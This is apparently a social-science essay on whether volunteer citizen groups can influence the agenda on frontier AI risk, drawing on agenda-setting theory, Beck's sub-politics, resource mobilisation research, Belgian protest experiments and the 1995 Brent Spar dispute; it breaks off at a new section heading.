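# Can Citizen Groups Set the Public Agenda on Frontier AI Risk?

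## What counts as a citizen group setting the agenda on a technology?

In political science, an agenda is the list of issues that receive attention at a given time. Setting the agenda means getting an issue onto that list or changing how people understand an issue already on it. Governments, companies and scientists have done most of the agenda-setting on new technologies, though citizens have sometimes influenced it too, most famously on nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The sociologist Ulrich Beck used the term "sub-politics" for decisions and conflicts that shape a society from outside its parliaments and parties. Since about 2023, a few small volunteer groups have been trying to influence frontier AI from outside these institutions.

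Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a few companies build. Critics say that people could misuse these systems, for instance to break into computer networks or help make a weapon, and that developers could lose control of a system that pursues goals nobody chose and that nobody can stop. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to mobilise the public on AI, counts human extinction among the possible outcomes. People disagree about how likely any of this is.

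For now, the companies mostly decide how to build these systems and when to release them. Governments have set some rules for this, but the rules have not been very stable. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a transparency regime, but the Trump administration later rescinded the order, according to Transformer's article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

### Citizen groups and their neighbours

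A citizen group is a campaign that depends mainly on volunteers and public support, and has little money or official standing compared with its opponents. Donor-funded expert organisations also press governments about AI, as do scientists who sign open letters, employees who protest against their employers, and company-funded campaigns. For this question, it would be a mistake to group them all together as "civil society" or "the AI safety movement".

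In *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, Cobb and Elder (1971) asked where policy issues come from and why officials attend to some groups sooner than others. An official may owe a group something or feel that he belongs to it. A group may have more money, or be better at using what it has. It may be too important to the economy to ignore, as big business and farmers are. The public may also respect its members, as it does doctors, lawyers and church leaders.

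A citizen group starts with little of the prestige, bargaining power, access or money that other groups seeking to influence AI can draw on. An open letter from eminent scientists makes news because of who signed it. Engineers at an AI company can stop work. Expert organisations have access to decision-makers, and Transformer describes an "inside game" in which people worried about AI take jobs in the companies' own laboratories, in government and in think tanks. Industry has money. Leading the Future, a network of American election-spending committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. If a citizen group gets a result, it is evidence of what people without standing can do, which a law obtained by well-connected experts would not be.

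Real campaigns often mix these categories. A volunteer group may accept a grant and hire an organiser, and a professor may join its marches. The study by Trippenbach and colleagues also came out of this overlap. Two of its authors work for a foundation, one for an agency and one for a think tank, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to find out which would move the public to act. A rough way to classify a mixed case is to ask what would end it. A campaign that would collapse without its volunteers is a citizen group, even if it pays a few salaries, but one that would collapse if a single donor withdrew probably isn't, however many people come to its rallies. Many cases will fall in between, and for those it is more useful to describe the mixture than to choose a label.

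### Whose agenda?

There are at least three agendas (media, public and policy), and a campaign can change one without changing the others. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) trace the usual labels for research on these agendas to Dearing and Rogers (1996).

McCombs defines the media agenda as a news organisation's pattern of coverage over a week, a month or a year, which researchers can measure by counting stories. They commonly measure the public agenda through opinion polls, using some version of Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. The policy agenda is close to what Cobb and Elder call an institutional agenda, the concrete items that a particular body has scheduled for serious consideration, such as those on a legislature's calendar or a court's docket. Cobb and Elder also describe a looser "systemic" agenda, which includes all the controversies that a political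 community regards as its legitimate business. An issue can remain on the systemic agenda for years without reaching any institutional agenda. They hypothesise that political conflict generally becomes more intense and frequent as the gap between the two agendas widens.

AI shows how far apart the lists can be. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the study's authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. As Trippenbach and colleagues report, people who answered without prompting ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This came after more than two years of heavy news coverage. Yet in various polls around 60 per cent said that the loss of control over AI concerned them. The ranking measures salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others, and salience is a separate matter from which side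 they take. A politician can safely ignore a majority that wants regulation if hardly anyone in it would change a vote over the subject. (The survey comes from an organisation that wants AI to rank higher, and it is a reading from mid-2025.)

The policy agenda is the hardest of the three for an outsider to enter. Officials have limited time, and recurring business takes up much of it. Cobb and Elder add that an item gets on the agenda only if at least some key decision makers want it there, and that a new group often has to establish its legitimacy before anyone considers its argument. Their example is the American movement against the Vietnam War, which won little public support while students led it and gained more once business groups, military leaders, clergy and senators joined. Some subjects face a further obstacle because people think government should not deal with them at all, as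 was the case for decades with federal aid to schools in the United States.

### The power to keep an issue off

These obstacles favour people who are content with the status quo. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, argued that this is a form of power, and that researchers who study only the decisions a government takes will miss it. They called it nondecision-making, which means using a community's dominant values, rules and institutions to limit what comes up for decision to "safe" issues. This differs from a council's decision to reject a request after debating it, because the request never reaches the council.

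Their illustration comes from an earlier study of a small American town. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled every question by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. So they said nothing. Nobody had refused them anything, and a list of the town's decisions would not have included their grievances.

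Bachrach and Baratz replied to the objection that a nondecision cannot be observed by arguing that the grievance can be, and so can the rules and habits that hold it down. Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), complained that the concept does not separate covert control by particular people from a general bias in the system that nobody directs. He has a point, and it matters for technology, because a company that quietly gets a safety question struck from an inquiry is doing something different from a society that assumes engineering is for engineers. The concept seems safe to use where there is a record of the grievance and someone can name the rule or practice that blocked it. Without both, people may have been silent only because they were content.

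An advantaged group can also keep challengers out more subtly, by making small concessions early. Cobb and Elder remark that such a group is tactically careless if it doesn't make small accommodations to demands that might otherwise reach the agenda on their own. By conceding first, the group keeps control over how the demand is interpreted. An early voluntary promise from a company could therefore be a sign of outside pressure, an attempt to head it off, or quite possibly both.

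### Five levels of influence

Scholars have proposed many scales for what a campaign achieves. Schumaker's, from 1975, is among the more useful: in the summary by Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of research on social movements, it grades a government's response by access, agenda, policy, output and impact. But it covers only governments, and companies settle much of what happens with a technology. A scale that takes in both has these levels:

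1. Attention: journalists, the public or officials take notice of the issue.
2. Terms of debate: people outside the group, its opponents included, adopt its framing, that is, its account of what the problem is, who causes it and what would solve it.
3. Procedure: an authority opens a hearing or an inquiry, or lets new people speak in one.
4. Commitment: a legislature passes a law, or a company makes a public promise.
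5. Conduct: someone builds something different, or doesn't build it.

Suppose a company applies to build a solvent plant at the edge of a town. The council's planning form covers traffic, noise and jobs, so the council discusses those. A dozen residents start to argue that solvent vapour will drift into the primary school. The local paper runs the story and people in the town talk about it (attention). In autumn the councillors and the plant's manager were arguing about lorries, but by spring they are arguing about how far the tanks should stand from the school (terms of debate). The council then calls a hearing on air quality, which its form didn't cover (procedure), and the company signs an undertaking to keep the tanks a kilometre from the school (commitment). Conduct is whether the tanks are actually a kilometre away two years later.

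In the strict sense, a group has set the agenda once the authorities take up its issue in roughly its own terms. In the town, this happens at the hearing, because a hearing is an item on a docket. Attention alone is not enough, since the paper might have covered the residents as a nuisance who blocked the high street. No law has to pass, so the residents could set the agenda and still lose the vote.

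Campaigns don't always move through the levels in order. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea, and Greenpeace called a boycott. Sales fell, notably in Germany, and Shell dropped the plan within weeks. Giugni describes a boycott that frightened the company, and his account includes no new law. Campaigns can also lose what they have gained. Piven and Cloward, two scholars of protest whose work Giugni reviews, held that governments usually withdraw their concessions once the unrest subsides.

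What the levels leave out is how the other side treats the group itself. The sociologist William Gamson, who studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, measured this separately. He asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. The answers can come apart, which gives four outcomes. In the town they would look like this:

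| | The tanks move | The tanks stay where the company wanted them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The council and company accept the residents as spokesmen | Full response: they negotiate the new site with the residents | Co-optation: the residents get seats on an advisory panel |
| They do not accept them | Preemption: the company moves the tanks and never answers the residents' letters | Collapse: the residents give up |

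Co-optation is easy to mistake for progress because the residents now attend meetings and receive minutes, but it may still have some value. Rochon and Mazmanian, whose work Giugni also reviews, argue that a group wins substantial gains more easily after it has won some acceptance. Giugni is wary of the word "success" because members of one movement often want different things and many of a movement's effects are unintended. The five levels avoid some of these problems because they describe what changed without judging whether the change was good.

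### Did the group cause it?

If the tanks do end up a kilometre from the school, the residents will take the credit, but the company's insurer may have insisted on that distance all along. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb attributes this kind of difficulty to "causal complexity", meaning that interest groups, public opinion, the mass media and political parties all influence the same decisions as a movement does. Giugni points out that even in the Brent Spar case, nobody can rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, persuaded Shell to give way.

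Three tests narrow the possibilities. They suit single cases, where there are too few campaigns to compare by statistics.

One test is whether the group raised the matter first, which can usually be settled by checking dates. If a health inspector had written to the council about vapour a year before the residents met, the residents did not introduce the idea. They may still deserve credit for reviving a warning that everyone had ignored, so failing this test weakens a claim to have started the debate more than a claim to have changed the decision.

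Crediting a citizen group with setting the agenda requires evidence that links the group to the decision. Good evidence would be minutes that quote the residents' submission, a councillor's explanation of why she changed her mind, or a planning condition that copies the residents' wording. If a march in May is followed by a new rule in June, the timing alone does not show that the march led to the rule.

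The third question is whether the result would have happened anyway. It is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe the same town without its residents' group. The best substitutes are a similar town where no one campaigned and the company's plans from before the dispute began. If the answers to the first two questions are yes and this one remains unknown, the evidence supports only the claim that the group contributed to the result.

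Large samples don't solve the problem. Gamson concluded from his 53 groups that organisation and tactics helped to explain who succeeded. Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that neither had any effect, and that success depended on whether the country was in a broad national crisis. According to Giugni, most other reanalyses supported Gamson at least in part.

Citizen groups cannot easily claim to have been the first to draw attention to frontier AI risk. In 2023, prominent scientists and heads of AI companies signed a short statement from the Center for AI Safety warning of the extreme risks. Trippenbach and colleagues judge it the most successful effort so far to win public and media attention for them. A volunteer group that claims to have put those risks on the agenda has to show what it added to a warning from people whom journalists and ministers were already inclined to listen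 to.

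## What does the theory of sub-politics predict?

Dates and documents can show whether a campaign influenced a decision, but not why people without money or standing would ever manage it. Ulrich Beck offered an explanation in *Risk Society* (Beck, 1992), first published in German in 1986. In the preface to the English edition, he warned that he was not doing empirical research. He called the work "projective social theory" and admitted that it had no methodological safeguards. Anyone who wants predictions to check against real campaigns therefore has to work them out from his argument.

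### How technology escapes the vote

Beck's theory starts from the claim that modern dangers come from knowledge and from technology that works. When chemists get better at making pesticides, for example, farmers use more of them, and the residue ends up in the water. People in earlier societies could blame a flood or a plague on nature or the gods, but nobody can blame a reactor accident on either, because somebody decided to build the reactor.

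Most people cannot detect such dangers. Nobody can taste a low dose of radiation, and even a chemist needs a laboratory to find dioxin in milk. Beck thought only people with technical training could recognise the risks in many fields or think of ways to avoid them. Everyone else depends on experts, some of whom work for the firms whose products create the risks.

Nobody voted on any of this, Beck argues, because industrial societies split each person into two roles. As citizens, people elect a government, which needs their consent. As owners or employees, they pursue private interests, and what they do there counts as business and engineering. Businesses could introduce new machinery without anyone's consent, even if it put people out of work or ruined a landscape, because nearly everybody assumed that technical progress was social progress. "Progress replaces voting," Beck wrote. Trade unions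 and employers shared the assumption, so they argued about who should bear the burdens of a new technology and seldom about whether to have it.

Parliaments get involved late because companies keep their investment plans secret from competitors, and politicians tend to hear of a technology only after someone has invested in it. By then capital and jobs depend on it, so an objection looks like an attack on the economy. Ministers end up defending a decision they did not make and dealing with its side effects. Beck borrowed a description of this delay from the political scientist Martin Jänicke, in which today's problems come from yesterday's investments, and counter-measures will arrive tomorrow and perhaps work the day after.

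Beck's most detailed example is in vitro fertilisation. Specialists tested it on animals and then offered it to patients. By early 1984 German clinics counted more than 600 children conceived this way, while expert commissions around the world were still writing their reports on the consequences. No parliament had decided that it should begin. Beck didn't accuse the doctors of acting dishonestly. He thought medicine was an extreme case because one profession controlled the research, the training and the clinics that applied the results. An engineer in a chemical firm has much less freedom, since the firm decides what to do with an invention.

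When the dangers become visible, people stop believing that technical progress is always social progress, and they begin to see the choice of a reactor site as a decision that could have gone differently. They can also contest it, because earlier generations won the right to sue, to publish and to organise. Beck thought that judges were using their independence more boldly, and that when expert witnesses contradicted each other, the judge had to choose between them. Journalists could do even more, because Beck wrote that officials often ignored expensive investigations their own agency had ordered until television or a mass-circulation paper reported the findings.

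Beck was thinking of the West German conflicts over nuclear power, in which protesters faced the state directly while employers and unions looked on. But he warned that a loss of faith in progress does not in itself slow a technology down. Work on genetic engineering, for example, continues even if churches protest and committees hold hearings.

### Two meanings of one word

Beck confusingly used "sub-politics" for both sides of this conflict. Sometimes he meant the power of firms, laboratories and clinics to change how people live without asking them, and sometimes what citizens, courts and journalists do about that power. He even included private life, arguing that couples' decisions about whether to have children affect pensions and the labour market, and that no minister can overrule those decisions.

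"Sub-politics is growing" could mean that companies have escaped control or that citizens have begun to control them. We can call the first "company sub-politics" and the second "citizen sub-politics". By *World Risk Society* (1999), Beck was using "sub-politics" mostly to mean citizens acting directly, bypassing parties and parliaments.

Companies have an advantage over citizens because a laboratory can simply start work on a new technique before anyone knows the consequences. Until someone has tried it, critics can only speculate, so specialists find it easy to call them uninformed. The technology already exists by the time there is evidence of its consequences.

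Beck's interest in citizen sub-politics also explains why he didn't see falling interest in elections as apathy. Holzer and Sørensen's Danish article *Politik i det refleksive moderne* summarises his view that people who watch only the traditional arenas are looking for politics "in the wrong places". The phrase comes from his 1993 book, which appeared in English as *The Reinvention of Politics*.

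### Who has to prove what

A hazard can open a decision to the public only if someone can show that the hazard exists. Beck's term "relations of definition", which echoes Marx's "relations of production", refers to the rules that settle who must prove a hazard, to whom, and by what standard. A company that benefits from these rules can win an argument about safety without having the better evidence.

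Scott Lash and Brian Wynne give a good example in their introduction to the English edition of Beck's book. British farm workers complained that herbicides were making people ill. The government referred the matter to its Pesticides Advisory Committee, made up largely of toxicologists, who consulted the laboratory literature and found no risk. The workers came back with a thicker dossier of medical cases, and the committee dismissed it as anecdotal. After more objections the committee again reported no danger, but this time on the condition that the manufacturer made the herbicide correctly and the workers used it correctly. The workers were the experts on correct use, and they knew that instructions got lost, that protective clothing was often inadequate and that people sprayed in the wrong weather because the job had to get done.

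So the workers had to prove their case to a committee of toxicologists, by the standard of published laboratory studies. If the manufacturer had had to prove that the herbicide was safe on an ordinary farm, with half the equipment missing, the same facts could have led to a different verdict. Beck discussed a similar reform, which he attributed to people who wanted an ecological version of the welfare state. They wanted to insure the public against damage to health from pollution, and to relieve victims of the legal burden of proving what had made them ill. Beck had doubts about the plan as a whole, because he saw a danger of excessive bureaucracy and thought its supporters were wrong to assume that modern society has a political control centre.

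This is also a clear case of what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision, since the workers put their grievance on record and the rule that blocked it is easy to identify. It is harder to tell whether people have a grievance when they stay silent. After the Chernobyl accident left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, many sheep farmers suspected that some of it had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site. According to Lash and Wynne, the farmers were reluctant to say so because their relatives and friends worked there. An opinion poll might well have counted them as content for that reason.

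*Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (Beck, 2009) connects these rules to a conflict between people who take risks and people who bear them. The risk-takers make the decisions and could avoid the danger, while the people who bear the risks have no say and are harmed as a "side effect". It is often hard to hold anyone responsible, because science, business and government each contribute to the danger and none answers for the whole. Beck called this organised irresponsibility. He wanted to democratise the relations of definition, and he expected catastrophes to help, because each new one reminds people of earlier ones and makes the rules more visible.

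A campaign may therefore gain more by shifting the burden of proof than by stopping a single factory, because the new rule will also apply to the next one.

### Five predictions

Beck never drew up a list of predictions. These five are a reconstruction from his argument, with the evidence that would count against each.

1. Issues arise outside parliament. If firms decide first and legislatures hear later, then citizens, dissenting scientists or journalists should raise a hazard before any party does. A ministry or parliamentary committee that got there first would count against Beck.

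2. Firms may give way before governments do. A government that has tied its economic policy to a technology finds it hard to back down, whereas a company can lose customers within days and change course without a vote. Beck noticed that pollution which industry had called technically unavoidable could become one option among several once the public objected. It would count against him if companies nearly always waited for a law.

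3. Media access and counter-experts matter more than money. Counter-experts are qualified people who contest the official assessment. They give journalists and judges a reason to doubt it, and politicians who ignore the resulting coverage risk losing votes. Beck did concede that news is a business and that concentrations of capital limit what it can do. The prediction fails if groups with wide coverage and good experts regularly lose to richer opponents.

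4. Unlikely coalitions form. Hazards cut across class and party, and they also divide business, since a pollution rule that costs one industry money creates a market for another. Beck later wrote that global risks "press-gang" people who want nothing to do with one another. If all the opponents of a technology came from a milieu that already disliked its makers, he would be wrong.

5. Institutions discredit themselves through accidents. When an authority has promised safety, a disaster does more damage to its reputation than any leaflet could. Contrary evidence would be an accident that left public trust intact, or a collapse of trust where nothing had gone wrong.

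Some of these predictions are much easier to satisfy than others. The second is hard to refute with one case because it includes the word "may", so testing it requires a pattern across many cases. The fourth is interesting only if the unlikely allies made a difference, since almost any large campaign has a few.

### The Brent Spar

The 1995 dispute over the Brent Spar is about as favourable a case for Beck as there is. The Spar was a 14,500-ton floating oil-storage tank, installed in the 1970s, which Shell wanted to sink in the deep Atlantic. According to Times Higher Education, Shell had followed the recommendation of a three-year scientific study that cost £1 million. Reuters Events adds that the plan would have been legal, that Shell had consulted the British government and the statutory consultees, and that other European governments had not protested.

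Greenpeace says that sinking the Spar was estimated to cost £19 million, and dismantling it on land £41 million. It also says that Shell would eventually have to scrap some 400 other North Sea platforms, and that the company presented the Spar to the government as a test case.

Greenpeace activists occupied the installation at the end of April. Until then, according to Times Higher Education, the plan to sink it had been an environmental "non-issue". EBSCO's *Brent Spar occupation* lists fourteen volunteers on the platform. Shell sent a team to remove them on 22 May, bad weather delayed it, and the occupation ended the next day. Greenpeace then went to court, but an English judge refused to hear the case because he thought the English courts had no jurisdiction. But the European Parliament passed a resolution against the dumping in May, the German, Danish and Swedish governments deplored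 the plan, and in June the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, raised it with the British prime minister, John Major.

Meanwhile, German drivers were avoiding Shell's petrol stations. The call for a boycott crossed party lines, according to DW's *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On* (2005). IMD's business-school case study, *Brent Spar platform controversy (B)*, describes a significant loss of market share in Central Europe within weeks. The Los Angeles Times (1995) also mentions a handful of attacks on Shell service stations, particularly in Germany.

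On 20 June Shell gave way and announced that it would seek a licence to dismantle the Spar on land. Associated Press' *Shell Gives In, Won't Sink Rig* reports that the company still called deep-sea disposal "the best practicable environmental option" but said it had taken other people's objections to heart. The reversal embarrassed the British government, which had defended the plan throughout. Hacke (2023) recounts that Major called Shell "wimps".

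Greenpeace had also made a serious mistake about how much oil remained in the Spar. On 16 June it claimed more than 5,500 tonnes, against Shell's figure of 100 tonnes. The Los Angeles Times explains that the sampling equipment had stuck in a pipe, so the sample came from there instead of the storage tank. Peter Melchett of Greenpeace apologised to Shell that September. The Independent reported that Shell welcomed the apology.

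The mistaken figure appeared four days before Shell's reversal, after the occupation and the European Parliament's resolution. It cannot have started the dispute, though it may have added to the pressure at the end. Greenpeace says the idea that it was wrong about the whole issue is a media myth. It did lose some credibility, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Brent Spar Campaign*, but the case still strengthened demands for stricter environmental standards in the oil industry.

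Beck's first two predictions hold up well. The issue arose outside parliament, and the company backed down while the government that had supported it was still defending the plan. The fourth holds up fairly well too, since Kohl, a conservative, was a very unlikely ally of people who had occupied an oil installation.

The third prediction looks weaker. Greenpeace had media attention, but its best-known piece of counter-expertise was wrong, and Shell lost despite its three-year study. According to Times Higher Education, the environmental merits of the options played little part once the controversy reached its height. That suggests coverage mattered a great deal and expertise much less. The case also doesn't show that a group can succeed without money. Greenpeace could afford to commission a report on the disposal plan the summer before, land activists by helicopter and sustain an occupation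 for about three weeks. It was poor only compared with Shell, so its success is weak evidence that a small volunteer group could do the same.

The fifth prediction doesn't come into it, because there had been no accident.

By June several governments also opposed the plan, so consumers did not beat Shell by themselves. The record doesn't settle whether the boycott or Kohl's opposition would have been enough alone. Shell's retreat also covered only one installation, and a rule for the others had to come from states. In 1998 the governments that belong to the OSPAR Convention, which protects the north-east Atlantic, banned the dumping of most disused offshore installations.

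### Is this really political power?

One objection to Beck is that he uses one name for very different kinds of influence. A government can fine a company or imprison its directors, while the closest thing a citizen group has is a boycott, which works only while customers keep it up and only if they can buy the company's products elsewhere. Ordinary people do not buy reactor parts, so they cannot boycott the firm that makes them. On this view, citizens may influence decisions, but it is misleading to suggest that they rival parliament.

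The objection applies to company sub-politics as well. Experts often influence decisions through what the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption. They study messy evidence and pass on a conclusion, and other people act on it without seeing the evidence. A toxicologist who tells a minister that a herbicide is safe has absorbed his uncertainty, but he is free to ignore her. If this kind of influence makes her a political actor, a weather forecaster may be one too.

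I think this is less damaging than it looks, because it helps to explain how citizens can have influence without sanctions.

Once counter-experts have shown how messy the evidence is, the minister has to make up his own mind in public, much like Beck's judges when witnesses contradict each other. A citizen group may not need to prove that it is right if it can show that officials have no grounds to be sure. But a company that dislikes a regulator's finding can also hire experts to cast doubt on it, and it can usually afford more of them than a citizen group can.

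### Whose hazards, and whose protests?

Beck's examples are also rather narrow. He drew them largely from West Germany in the 1970s and 1980s, a rich democracy with independent courts and a free press. He often chose examples from nuclear power, chemicals and genetics, where the worst case is frightening and easy to report. If he had started from damp housing or accidents on building sites, he might have concluded that many dangers still fall mainly on the poor, who seldom get them into the news.

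Mythen, in *Ulrich Beck A Critical Introduction*, describes risk as more or less omnipresent in contemporary culture. But people can share a worry without having the same means to act on it. Lousley, in *Risk and Power*, raises a related objection to Beck's later idea that global dangers force humanity together. She finds it abstract and thinks it pays too little attention to power relations.

In the 2009 article, Beck wrote that climate change worsens existing inequalities and also dissolves them, since even the richest are less able to escape as the threat grows. He also asked who has the power to divert danger onto others. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he forgot who suffers, but it doesn't address who gets to protest. The activists he admired in *Risk Society* included physicians and nuclear engineers, and he remarked that they argued well, were well organised and in some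 cases had their own periodicals. Cobb and Elder would have recognised them as people officials already had some reason to hear.

### Can it last without the state?

Beck doubted that citizen sub-politics could rely on its own strength. He thought independent courts and media were essential, but that past experience showed they were not enough. He also wanted a legal right, which he compared to the right to strike, protecting alternative professional practice and criticism within organisations, so that an engineer could report a risk she had seen at work. Citizens may campaign for such a right, but they need a legislature to enact it.

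The state also keeps control of public funding and the police. Beck nevertheless wanted official politics to have a fairly modest role, setting general legal conditions, protecting existing rights and helping to produce consensus. This seems to understate its importance, because the legal conditions determine whether a resident can sue and whether a whistleblower keeps her job. People who bypass parliament still depend on it to leave those protections in place.

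### When do citizens win?

Beck never said when to expect citizens to win. In his theory, visible hazards open decisions to challenge, but he did not say how visible they must be or how long the challenge takes to have an effect. He also said that technology can continue despite widespread criticism. His readers can therefore say that the hazard politicised a project if protesters stop it, or that progress never needed consent if they fail. Both explanations may be correct after the event, but they don't help much in predicting the outcome.

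It probably helped Greenpeace that Shell sold petrol under its own name to people who could easily buy it elsewhere, that a practical alternative to dumping the Brent Spar existed, and that the Spar was a large, strange object for photographers to capture. If the Spar had belonged to a company that sold only crude oil to refineries, activists could still have occupied it, but drivers could not have boycotted its owner. Beck's general argument about modern hazards would apply equally to both companies.

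He was also unsure what frightened people would do. They might join a citizens' initiative. But with Germany's past in mind, he feared that if governments kept denying risks and a shock then came, the public could become apathetic and cynical, or long for a "strong hand".

A danger that has not yet happened is also harder to campaign against. Beck defined risk as the anticipation of catastrophe, and argued that people experience risk largely through the media. Opponents of the Brent Spar plan could point to an actual tank, but campaigners who warn that developers may lose control of a future AI system have to persuade people to act on something they can only anticipate. Beck's theory gives them some reason to think this is possible, but little guidance on how to do it.

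## By what steps can a group with little money change what others debate?

Beck did not explain why a few challengers get a hearing while most do not. In the 1970s, a group of American sociologists looked for the explanation in organisation and money. If they were right, a small volunteer campaign would usually be ignored.

### The case for money

Most theories of protest before 1977 started from grievances. They held that people suffered, came to share a belief about the cause, and then organised. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent to supply a movement. Constant discontent can't explain why one cause has an office and a mailing list and another has nothing. They thought the difference depended on who could gather labour and money, and that organisers sometimes defined or even created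 the grievance.

Their example is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. After the American Medical Association claimed that the elderly were not complaining about their medical care, a lobbying group set up by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised them to press for a bill already before Congress. Older people no doubt needed money for doctors, but the groups that spoke for them did not grow directly out of that need.

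McCarthy and Zald distinguish people who agree with a movement from people who give it time or money. Many of those who give are "conscience constituents", who won't benefit directly if the campaign succeeds. People with more time and money to spare tend to have fewer grievances, so a poor people's movement is likely to depend on outsiders. It also has to compete with entertainment, churches and clubs for their spare time and money. On this view, a poll in which most people say they worry about AI is weak evidence that they will come to meetings.

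Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups, drawn from a list he compiled from historical works, gives the theory some support. About half the groups won new advantages for the people they spoke for, though those that wanted to replace their opponents nearly always failed. McCarthy and Zald cite his evidence that material benefits keep members involved. Gamson also found that groups with a formal structure and a central leadership did better, but Goldstone reanalysed the same groups and found that organisation made no difference.

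McCarthy and Zald admitted that they had relied on American cases, mostly on the left. In *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list for students, the sociologist Pamela Oliver calls some of their hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful. The theory is also hard to refute, because McCarthy and Zald count legitimacy and volunteer labour as resources along with money. If a poor group wins, defenders of the theory can always attribute its success to legitimacy or volunteer labour.

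### Borrowing someone else's power

In *Protest as a Political Resource* (1968), the political scientist Lipsky asked how people with nothing to bargain with win concessions. He imagined fifteen people sitting uninvited in a mayor's office. They can't make the mayor do anything, and they have nothing he wants. But reporters may cover the sit-in, and some readers will be people whose opinion matters to him, such as his voters. If those readers react, or if he thinks they might, he has a reason to respond.

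These third parties don't need to share the protesters' aims. A voter who would never join a tenants' union may still dislike reading that children in her city sleep among rats.

A protest leader has to please several audiences at once. Angry speeches keep members loyal and attract cameras, but they also put off possible allies, and officials don't like to negotiate with people who have just called them criminals. Arranging press conferences also takes time away from running the office. Lipsky thought a movement could reduce these conflicts by having different groups speak to different audiences.

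Hardship can attract attention. Young children and their parents came by bus from Mississippi to Washington to defend the funding of Head Start, a preschool programme. Lipsky thought the courage and expense of the journey won them respect that a protest at home might not have.

He did not think poverty was an advantage. A group needs enough money for a telephone, rent and leaflets, and often a lawyer or planner who can help more than one evening a week. Below some threshold of resources, it has no influence. He also suspected that blocking a policy was easier than getting a new one adopted, partly because it takes less money and expertise.

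This puts his view closer to McCarthy and Zald's than it first appears. They mention his work and treat protest as one way for a poor group to attract attention and resources from sympathetic outsiders. The remaining dispute is over how many resources a group needs before it starts.

Officials can also satisfy the third parties without satisfying the protesters. A mayor can tour a slum with photographers or commission an expensive study. Lipsky described New York housing agencies that had special arrangements for cases in the news, so tenants who caused enough concern got repairs quickly while everyone else waited as usual. On the five levels of influence, these tenants won attention, perhaps a commitment, and in a few buildings a change in conduct, but the agencies' general practice did not change.

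### What reaches parliament?

Lipsky's account depends heavily on journalists. Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues tested that part of it in *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect*, using monthly records from six Western European countries between 1995 and 2011. The records covered about 62,000 parliamentary questions and 158,000 newspaper stories, plus 4,925 protests reported by newspapers in five of the countries. They sorted the records by issue and checked whether protest coverage of an issue predicted later parliamentary questions about it.

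Protest coverage had only a slight effect on parliamentary questions. When an issue's share of protest coverage rose by one percentage point, its share of parliamentary questions rose by 0.013 points. The effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much newspapers wrote about the issue overall. So it seems that newspapers first report a protest, then write more about its subject, and members of parliament then ask about it.

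For the sixth country, Belgium, the researchers used police records, which include marches that no newspaper mentioned. The marches in those records had no detectable effect on general news coverage. A march that nobody reports probably has very little effect on the agenda, however many people attend.

Influence also ran in the opposite direction. More parliamentary questions on an issue led to more news about it, and then to more reported protest. When a march and a parliamentary debate happen in the same season, the debate may therefore have led to the march.

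The effect of protest on general news coverage was a little larger in Britain, France and Spain, where power is more concentrated, than in the Netherlands and Switzerland, where more parties share it. Vliegenthart and colleagues suggest that when parliament has more parties, one of them has often raised the issue before anyone marches. In *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, which followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000, Walgrave and Vliegenthart found that the effects of demonstrations also differed between parliament, government and legislation.

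Records like these can't show what a politician thinks when she sees a protest. Wouters and Walgrave therefore showed invented television reports to 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers, for *Demonstrating Power* (2017). Each report lasted about a minute and covered a march for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure. They made 32 versions, and each politician watched two. They wanted to test the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that protesters impress people in power by appearing worthy, united, numerous and committed.

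After each report, the politicians answered questions on scales from 0 to 10. The table gives the average difference in their answers between the weak and strong versions of each feature. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Feature | Weak version | Strong version | Salience | Agreement | Intention to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worthiness | Broken windows and arrests | Calm march | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
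| Unity | Some marched about asylum, others for peace in Syria | One demand | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
| Numbers | About 500 people, fewer than expected | More than 5,000, more than expected | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second march in a row, with a third planned | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

These differences are small. A march that was strong on all four features scored 6.4 for agreement, against 5.3 for one weak on all of them. Politicians' existing beliefs mattered far more. The model's predicted rating of the protest's importance was 9.37 for the most sympathetic kind of politician and 2.99 for the least. But politicians of all kinds responded to the features in much the same way, so stronger marches also impressed politicians who didn't already agree with the protesters.

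The politicians were also reporting what they might do, minutes after watching a clip at the researchers' request. A real group would first have to get on television. But asylum was an old and bitter issue in Belgium, and Wouters and Walgrave expect protest to have more effect on newer issues, where politicians have had less time to make up their minds.

Protest size mattered less in another Belgian experiment, with 1,003 local politicians. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, found that peaceful protests drew the most responsive reactions, while the influence of large ones was more limited to a party's agenda. This is more encouraging for a small group, which can keep a protest peaceful without spending money but can't easily find 5,000 people.

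### Changing the question and who answers it

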